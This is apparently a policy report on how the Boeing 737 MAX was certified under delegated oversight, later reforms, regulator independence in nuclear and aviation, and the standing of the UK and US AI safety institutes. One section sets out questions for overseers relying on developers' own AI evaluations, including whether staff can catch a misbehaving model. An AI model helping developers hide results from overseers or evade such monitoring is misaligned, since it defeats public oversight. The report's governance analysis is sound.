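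Similar handling also had commercial value, because airlines could move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

The FAA treated the MAX as a change to an existing design. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, but not the rest of the aircraft. The international reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. They thought the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover how changes interact or how pilots cope with them.

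### One sensor, more authority and a four-second assumption

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, steep turns at high speed. The software activated only when it detected both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a version that also worked at low speed, no longer needed the g-force signal, and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so a single bad reading could now activate it in ordinary flight. If the pilots corrected the movement, the software could start again five seconds later.

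The FAA's rules require more serious failures to be rarer. Boeing rated a false activation during extreme manoeuvres as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", and calculated the acceptable failure rate like this:

- limit for a hazardous failure = 1 in 10 million per flight hour
- assumed chance that the aircraft is in such a manoeuvre = 1 in 1,000
- system failures allowed = (1 in 10 million) ÷ (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 10,000 per flight hour

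The international reviewers said that this use of the 1-in-1,000 figure was not standard. Boeing used a lower rating, "major", for ordinary flight. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because under the FAA's rules no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

Both ratings depended on pilots responding correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could overcome. After ten seconds the stabiliser would have moved the full 2.5 degrees. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no study that supported the figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected something to go wrong.

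Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that four of Boeing's delegates (authorised representatives) knew of this result, but found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose it.

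### What the FAA was told

In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which earlier 737s had. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An FAA representative inside Boeing agreed to the plan. In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the design stayed the same.

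Hours after the managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing's certification documents were also hard to follow. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not mention that MCAS now worked at low speed. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which left out the details of Boeing's assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design. Some FAA staff did hear about MCAS in briefings, but they worked in separate groups, and nobody combined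 what they knew.

The FAA at first retained the review of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. It had also let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans at the start of the project, and it delegated more as work went on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not find this practice to be widespread at other companies. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had only 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each aircraft programme, and some of them were new to certification.

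### Two crashes

The day before the first accident, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the aircraft. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight and MCAS pushed the nose down, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log. On 29 October the next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

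On 7 November the FAA ordered operators to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, without naming MCAS. An FAA analysis in December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

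### What the investigations found

The FAA set up the international review in 2019 and invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own staff. The reviewers concluded that following every rule did not guarantee the safety of an aircraft whose systems interact in complicated ways. They thought the FAA would probably have required a formal paper on MCAS if its engineers had understood the software. Work on that paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

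The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in old designs. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The House Transportation Committee was much harsher on both organisations. It accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" that resulted from regulatory capture. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another airliner, the 787. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its language is partisan in places. But they worked from about 600,000 pages of records, and many of their most damaging findings come from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

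### Pressure on the delegates

In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's supervising office had also found undue pressure in interviews with Boeing's delegates and had asked for corrective action, so the regulator had some warning. Boeing's procedures made it harder for delegates to raise a concern by requiring them to try to settle a problem inside the company first, and to write a summary for their own unit if they spoke to an FAA engineer about it.

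In a draft survey of FAA safety employees from February 2020, 43% of those who replied also thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. Surveys like these measure perceptions, and people with grievances may be more likely to answer. Even so, a system that depends on delegates speaking up has a serious problem if more than a quarter of them fear the consequences.

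The pressure continued after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff, drawing on whistleblowers, reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### Whether delegation was at fault

The international reviewers wrote that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged. They attributed the failure to poor disclosure, fragmented documents and untested assumptions about pilots. An FAA engineer who had reviewed the same incomplete documents could easily have missed the danger too. Foreign regulators also accepted the MAX without noticing it.

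The same reviewers believed, however, that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. An FAA engineer who works on a system can ask for missing information, but has little occasion to after delegating the work. The delegates were also supposed to solve the disclosure problem, yet the FAA did not find out about the ten-second simulator result or the dependence on one sensor, although Boeing employees with a duty to the FAA knew about both. Delegation gave the FAA a reason to stop looking without supplying the information it needed, though it did not create the bad design.

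In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families, to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the only one of the two to stand trial. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025, after the company reached another settlement.

### The fix and the 2020 reform act

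The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Its review (FAA, 2022) listed several safety issues with the original software, including its use of one sensor, its repeated activation and the power of its stabiliser movements. The new software compares both sensors, activates once per event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

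That December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. These are the clauses that matter most for delegation, expertise and disclosure:

| Subject | What the act requires | What had gone wrong on the MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Manufacturers must tell the FAA how any system that can control an airliner without the pilots' command works and fails, and report later changes. A knowing violation can cost up to $1 million | Boeing played down MCAS and did not update key documents |
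| Limits on delegation | The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, except for routine tasks | Nobody at the FAA tested the four-second assumption |
| Safety assessments | The FAA must make manufacturers use realistic pilot response times | The times came from guidance for test pilots |
| Delegates | The FAA approves each new member of a company's unit and assigns its own specialists to advise them | Boeing chose its delegates and stood between them and the FAA |
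| Interference | A manager at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a delegate's work breaks the law, and delegates must report it | Delegates feared the consequences of reporting pressure |
| Expertise | Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit engineers, inspectors and human factors specialists | Few FAA staff were specialists in how pilots interact with machines |
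| Incentives | FAA managers' bonuses may not depend on meeting a manufacturer's schedule | Engineers believed that managers favoured industry |
| Outside review | The FAA must convene experts to examine manufacturers' delegated units and safety culture | Few outsiders had looked inside the units |

The act kept delegation and tried to repair the flow of information around it. Its disclosure clause goes furthest, because the duty falls on the company and applies whether or not the FAA has delegated the work. The clause's weak point is the word "knowingly", since a company can argue that a scattered description was careless rather than deliberate. Recruitment funding also takes years to produce experienced engineers. In February 2021 the inspector general still thought that "much work remains", according to Gates (2021), *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*. The inspector general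 made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but was not sure that the FAA could spot the next serious problem in Boeing's unit.

Congress also relaxed part of the act. It had barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 without a modern crew alerting system, which the 737 lacks. When Boeing could not get two remaining versions of the MAX certified in time, Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements. The FAA certified the smaller one, the MAX 7, in August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October with an enhanced angle-of-attack system. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the act.

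### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel at the factory to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. There was no record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

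The door plug accident was a failure in building the aircraft, while MCAS was a failure of design. It also happened when Boeing had less delegated authority than before. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. After the grounding, the FAA (2020) promised individual, in-person reviews of new aircraft. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes the loss of this authority to the door plug accident, but the FAA's own dates show that the loss came first. A government employee had therefore cleared the Alaska aircraft, but the panel was hidden behind the cabin wall, so the FAA's control of the final certificate did not help with a defect that had occurred earlier in the factory.

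In February 2024 the expert panel required by the 2020 act published its findings on Boeing, with 53 recommendations. It found that there was a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety, and that some staff were unsure how the company's several systems for reporting problems worked. Boeing had reorganised how it managed its delegates, which made retaliation harder, but managers could still affect the delegates' pay and layoff ranking.

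The FAA also capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap gave Boeing a strong reason to improve, because each month of lower output cost it sales. The agency sought $3.1 million in fines, a small fraction of the price of one airliner, for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

### Returning authority to Boeing

The FAA tried to give Boeing back its authority over airworthiness certificates in August 2023, but the door plug accident ended that attempt. According to the travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), the inspector general found that the agency had used no objective criteria and had based its 787 decision on only three inspections.

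The second attempt at delegation was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the agency reported "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both types and said that its inspectors would spend more time on earlier stages of production (FAA, 2026).

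Alternating weeks allowed a direct comparison between FAA and Boeing inspections, which the 2023 decision had lacked. But the FAA published no figures with its announcement, and Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs. At most, the trial could show that both sides found similar numbers of visible faults at the end of the line, where either would have been unlikely to find missing bolts behind a wall panel.

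The FAA has raised the production cap in steps and lets Boeing build 47 MAX aircraft a month. Boeing had not settled at that rate by late October 2026 and was aiming for 52 in the second half of 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). Boeing is also opening another 737 production line, but the FAA still had to complete an audit before the line could deliver aircraft, Johnsson and Ostrower reported in late November in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

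### Questions for anyone relying on a developer's AI evaluations

An overseer could have seen four warning signs on the MAX before the first crash, even without knowing that MCAS was dangerous. Each suggests a question for an AI institute, regulator or customer that relies on a developer's tests of its own model.

| Warning sign | Question to ask | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Late changes | What has changed in the model, its tools or its safeguards since the tests, and who decided that the results still applied? | A dated list of changes, with tests repeated after any that add abilities or remove limits |
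| Fragmented documents | Where can one person read what the model can do, what restrains it and what happens if the restraint fails? | One current document that links each claim to its evidence |
| Pressure on delegates | Can the people who ran the tests take a bad result straight to the overseer, and who sets their pay? | A direct contact, legal protection, and a survey run by someone outside the company |
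| Overseers outnumbered | How many people outside the company have checked the tests, and which ones did they repeat? | Named tests, chosen by the overseer, including some outside its usual areas |

The first question matters most for AI, because developers change their models often. A developer might test a model that can only answer questions, then let it run programs or work unattended for hours. The earlier result would then describe a less capable system, much as Boeing's early documents described a weaker MCAS. The overseer should also ask which human reactions the developer assumes in its safety argument. If a developer relies on staff to notice and stop a misbehaving model, it should show how long they take to do so without warning of the test.

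Requesting documents will not reveal a result that the developer has omitted from them, such as the ten-second simulator test. An overseer should therefore ask for a list of every evaluation the developer started, including those it abandoned, and for the worst result as well as the average. The access agreement can require this list where the law does not.

An AI safety institute could also adapt the FAA's alternate weeks to decide how far to trust a developer. The institute and the developer could test the same version of a model separately and exchange scores only when both had finished. If the scores agreed over several models, the institute could repeat fewer of those tests and spend the time on dangers the developer had not looked for.

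These signs are easier to recognise after a disaster. The FAA had far fewer engineers than Boeing on other airliners that turned out to be safe, and almost every large project has late changes. A poor answer to one question therefore calls for a closer look at that part of the evidence, but does not show that the model is dangerous. On the MAX, late changes, scattered documents, pressure and thin staffing all affected the same system, and the FAA responded by delegating its review of that system.

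## Separating promotion, regulation and accident investigation

Governments often separate safety regulation from industry promotion after a disaster, when they find that one agency was responsible for both. Congress ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation more than twenty years before the first 737 MAX crash, to try to distance the agency from the companies it regulates. Britain moved offshore platform safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive. Some countries also give accident investigation to a separate body.

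### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also built the country's nuclear weapons, to both encourage the new industry and regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. By the 1960s a growing number of critics thought its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

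A dispute over emergency cooling did particular damage to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. The AEC issued interim rules anyway. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules.

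By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) should not both promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October, and two new agencies replaced the AEC on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. A research agency took over development and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

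Four years after the split, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC, which had inherited most of the AEC's staff. The NRC then paid much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures that could grow into serious accidents.

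Abolishing the AEC ended a legal duty to promote nuclear power, but the NRC could still give too much weight to a plant owner's costs. In 2001 its staff suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had dangerous cracks, and they drafted an order to close it for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner the cost of an earlier shutdown.

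Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. A parliamentary inquiry blamed regulators who had come to serve the power companies, and a separate authority opened in 2012.

### The FAA's former dual mission

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. The Transportation Secretary and the head of the FAA assured the public that the airline was safe, although FAA staff had suggested in February that it might need to be recertified. ValuJet stopped flying in June under pressure from the FAA. That October Congress removed promotion from the FAA's priorities and put safety first.

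In 1996 Congress changed the FAA's instructions but little else. The FAA still has a legal duty to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", and manufacturers' engineers continued to make most of its compliance findings. In 2008 a congressional committee heard that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft that had missed mandatory inspections for cracks. More than 20 years after the reform, the House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX accused the FAA of regulatory capture. The 1996 change is a weak test of separation because it left the same people doing the same work with the same companies.

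### Britain's nuclear inspectors leave HSE

Britain's nuclear inspectors left the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) because ministers wanted new reactors and HSE struggled to hire enough inspectors on civil service terms. HSE had never had a duty to promote nuclear power. Tim Stone, a government adviser, recommended in 2008 that the inspectorate have more control over its own affairs. HSE turned it into an agency, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, in April 2011. The Energy Act 2013 made it a separate public corporation from April 2014, with more freedom over pay.

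The office recovers nearly all of its costs from the companies it regulates. When Parliament created it, the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no stake in whether anyone builds a reactor, was responsible for its governance. An AI institute that needs to pay more than the civil service could likewise start as an agency inside its department and become a separate body once Parliament has time to legislate.

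### Investigating accidents outside the Transportation Department

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 as part of the US Department of Transportation, which also includes the FAA. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner burst open over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, though the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the floor. The FAA could have ordered them, but its head made an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which asked airlines to modify the door. In March 1974 the same kind of door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

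Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of the Department of Transportation in April 1975 because it held that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of every other agency. The NTSB can enter an accident site, take away wreckage and demand records and testimony. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA may not send lawyers or insurers, but they lend the board specialists because few other people know the aircraft well enough. Only the board's members vote on the probable cause. Litigants cannot use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages.

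The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the Transportation Secretary must answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board reports that recipients have accepted more than 80% of its recommendations. An easy change to a manual counts the same in this rate as an expensive change to a fleet. After a cargo fire in 1988, the board recommended fire detection and suppression in the type of hold that later burned on the ValuJet flight that crashed in 1996. The FAA refused because of the cost, and required the equipment only after that crash. Railways took about 50 years to install the automatic braking that the board wanted, and Congress made it compulsory only after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people in 2008.

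An independent investigator can more easily publish findings that embarrass the regulator. In 2025 the NTSB named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause of the Alaska Airlines door plug accident.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misread their instructions and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to other airlines.

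The FAA started a national scheme for voluntary safety reports in 1975, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports the next year. A pilot or air traffic controller who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns, and the FAA agrees not to penalise the person for the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Researchers can use them to identify dangers but not to measure how common those dangers are, because people choose what to report.

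*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws lessons for overseeing AI models after their release from aviation safety reporting and the monitoring of medicines and financial transactions. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling a model in use, and finds that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. But these methods are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. Confidential reporting also depends on the company's cooperation, though it can help when an engineer wants to speak up and the company would prefer silence.

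The closest American attempt to copy the NTSB for software was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden's administration set up in 2022. Its members were officials and industry experts who served part-time, and it could not compel anyone to provide evidence. It still published a highly critical report in 2024 on how Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into government email accounts. No act of Congress protected the board, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

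An investigator of AI accidents would need a law that requires developers to keep records. Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, which usually survive a crash. The logs that show what an AI agent did, and which version of the model it ran on, belong to the developer, which may delete them within weeks.

### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident hurt every American company that owned a reactor. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve how its members ran their plants.

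INPO sends a team, including engineers from other companies, to each plant about every two years. The team watches the staff at work for around two weeks, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so they know whose plants are worst. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes every reactor owner contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor, so each company has a financial stake in the others' safety.

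INPO also relies on the NRC's power to close a plant. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that its management was at fault, and both the chairman and the president soon left.

American reactors ran at about 56% of their potential output in 1980 and have run at around 90% since the early 2000s, partly because they break down less often. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and the companies had strong commercial reasons to improve.

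Bhardwaj proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would test one another's models before release, share safety information and submit to outside auditors, with the state as "background enforcer". He concedes that such a body could become a cartel or a public relations exercise. Another difficulty is that AI developers compete directly, and a rival's inspectors could learn how to copy a model. Power companies mostly served separate regions, so visiting engineers learned little that could help their employers take the host's customers. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. Developers would accept inspection by a public institute more readily than by a competitor.

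### Boards, terms and budgets

Legislators have several ways to protect an agency from politicians and companies, and each has a cost.

| Protection | Example | What it prevents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people in charge | The NRC has up to five commissioners, with no more than three from one party | One appointee changing everything | Slow decisions and blurred responsibility |
| Fixed, staggered terms | NTSB members serve five years | A new government replacing everyone at once | Of little use if the government can dismiss members early |
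| Fees from industry | The Office for Nuclear Regulation charges nuclear companies | Cuts to save taxpayers' money | The agency's income depends on the firms it regulates |
| Money voted by the legislature | Congress funds the NTSB | Financial dependence on industry | The legislature can withdraw it, as it did from the Office of Technology Assessment |

After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator because it thought nobody was clearly in charge. President Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power. Fees only partly protect an agency. The NRC has to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, but Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend.

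### What the Supreme Court changed

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who uses that power.

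The case concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies at risk. Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

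The Supreme Court left room for Congress to protect officials from removal by the president if they exercise no executive power. The Court's definition of executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. An institute that only tests models and publishes the results does none of these, so Congress would have a better chance of protecting its director than of protecting the head of an AI regulator. The NTSB is a harder case because it mostly makes recommendations but also rules on appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended.

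Congress can still set the procedures an agency must follow, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party. The Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees. These measures can stop an agency from acting but cannot make it act, and a president could still dismiss members until too few remained for a quorum. An agency that cannot act could not approve projects that need its permission to start, such as new reactors, but it also could not stop companies from continuing a dangerous activity.

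In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, a proposal for a new American regulator, Sunstein (2026) suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss the regulator's members only for cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise. Britain has no equivalent constitutional obstacle to a binding guarantee, so Parliament could give AISI's director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal.

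### The case that the NRC stifled nuclear power

The best objection to a separate safety regulator is that it gets blamed for accidents but not for useful plants that are never built, so it demands too much caution. President Trump applied this argument to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that were later completed. Of those the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order attributes this to slow reviews, hourly fees that reward delay, and a refusal to weigh small radiation risks against the harm from other energy sources, such as air pollution.

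Some of the evidence supports him. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its design at the end of 2016 and got it in January 2023. It says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application.

The count of completed reactors is weaker evidence. Companies had cancelled dozens of orders before Three Mile Island, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors. Companies finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. They abandoned another two during construction and never started the other ten, mostly because natural gas had become cheap. Faster licensing would not have fixed the construction problems, although stricter rules had made reactors more complicated to build. Many of those rules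 came from the reforms after Three Mile Island, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Signs Executive Orders to Boost Nuclear Energy, Reduce Oversight*.

Congress had already accepted part of the criticism in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which requires the NRC to work efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The act also lowered fees for applicants with advanced designs. Trump's order went further and made facilitating nuclear power, while ensuring safety, part of the NRC's mission. This partly restores the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress ended in 1974. The order also gives the NRC 18 months at most to decide on a new reactor, enforces that limit with caps on fees, and calls for staff cuts outside areas such as licensing.

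The NRC finished several of the resulting rules in late 2026:

- **Evidence from other departments.** Applicants can reuse test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has authorised. Critics told the NRC that this could bypass independent civilian oversight, and the NRC replied that it would still carry out its own review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
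- **Public hearings.** Most hearings on contested applications must finish within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity. They can begin before NRC staff complete their technical review, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reported.
- **Outside experts.** The NRC is narrowing the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee would lose its automatic role in licence renewals and its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supports it, Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) shows.

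The NRC has to meet the new deadlines with less experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, FedScoop reported. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Once an application reaches the fee cap, the NRC also has to pay for any further questions itself.

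A legislature can take account of an industry's benefits without asking safety assessors to promote it. It could weigh the value of nuclear power when it sets the acceptable level of risk to the public, and leave the NRC to decide whether a particular reactor meets that level. Trump's order instead directs the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power in its licensing work, so the people who judge a reactor's safety also have to think about how much the country needs it.

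## Judging AI safety institutes against these precedents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can still refuse to license a reactor, even after the changes of 2026. AISI and CAISI have no such power, so their influence depends on their expertise, their access to models and how far their governments listen to them. In 2026 CAISI lost much of its standing in Washington, and AISI temporarily lost access to the newest American models.

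### AISI and CAISI in December 2026

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years. It estimated that AISI had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

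| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million, before the £120 million added in October 2026 | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from the loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, in a workforce more than three times the size of CAISI's | A small team that has lost people |
| Results | Publishes its testing software and some findings | Stopped publishing assessments of models in June 2026 |
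| Access to models | Voluntary, and interrupted for new American models during 2026 | Voluntary, under agreements with leading developers |
| Power over developers | None | None |

CAISI has skilled staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, and Transformer reported that many people rate the center's technical staff among the best in Washington. But when OpenAI and Anthropic published their test reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The reports may understate CAISI's work, because the center concentrates on national security and developers could not publish classified findings.

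AISI also has a more attentive government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's AI adviser as well. When AISI wrote to Andy Burnham at the end of November, he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. Leung's two jobs help findings reach ministers quickly, but they would make it awkward for AISI to publish a finding that embarrassed the Prime Minister. AISI has no more legal protection against political pressure than CAISI.

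The letter also shows a gap in AISI's method. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported that the letter warned AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that AISI described itself as highly uncertain about this. In the passages Burnham read out, the warning had neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can later check whether it was right. AISI could easily fix this by using the NCSC's fixed scale of probability terms.

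### How CAISI lost influence

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. Allen Astin survived a similar threat in 1953 because scientists rallied to him and he had years of test data to show. Burns had no such record after four days, and the objection seems to have been to his former employer. Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer, so a government that holds such work against candidates will have very few left.

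His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as the center's acting director.

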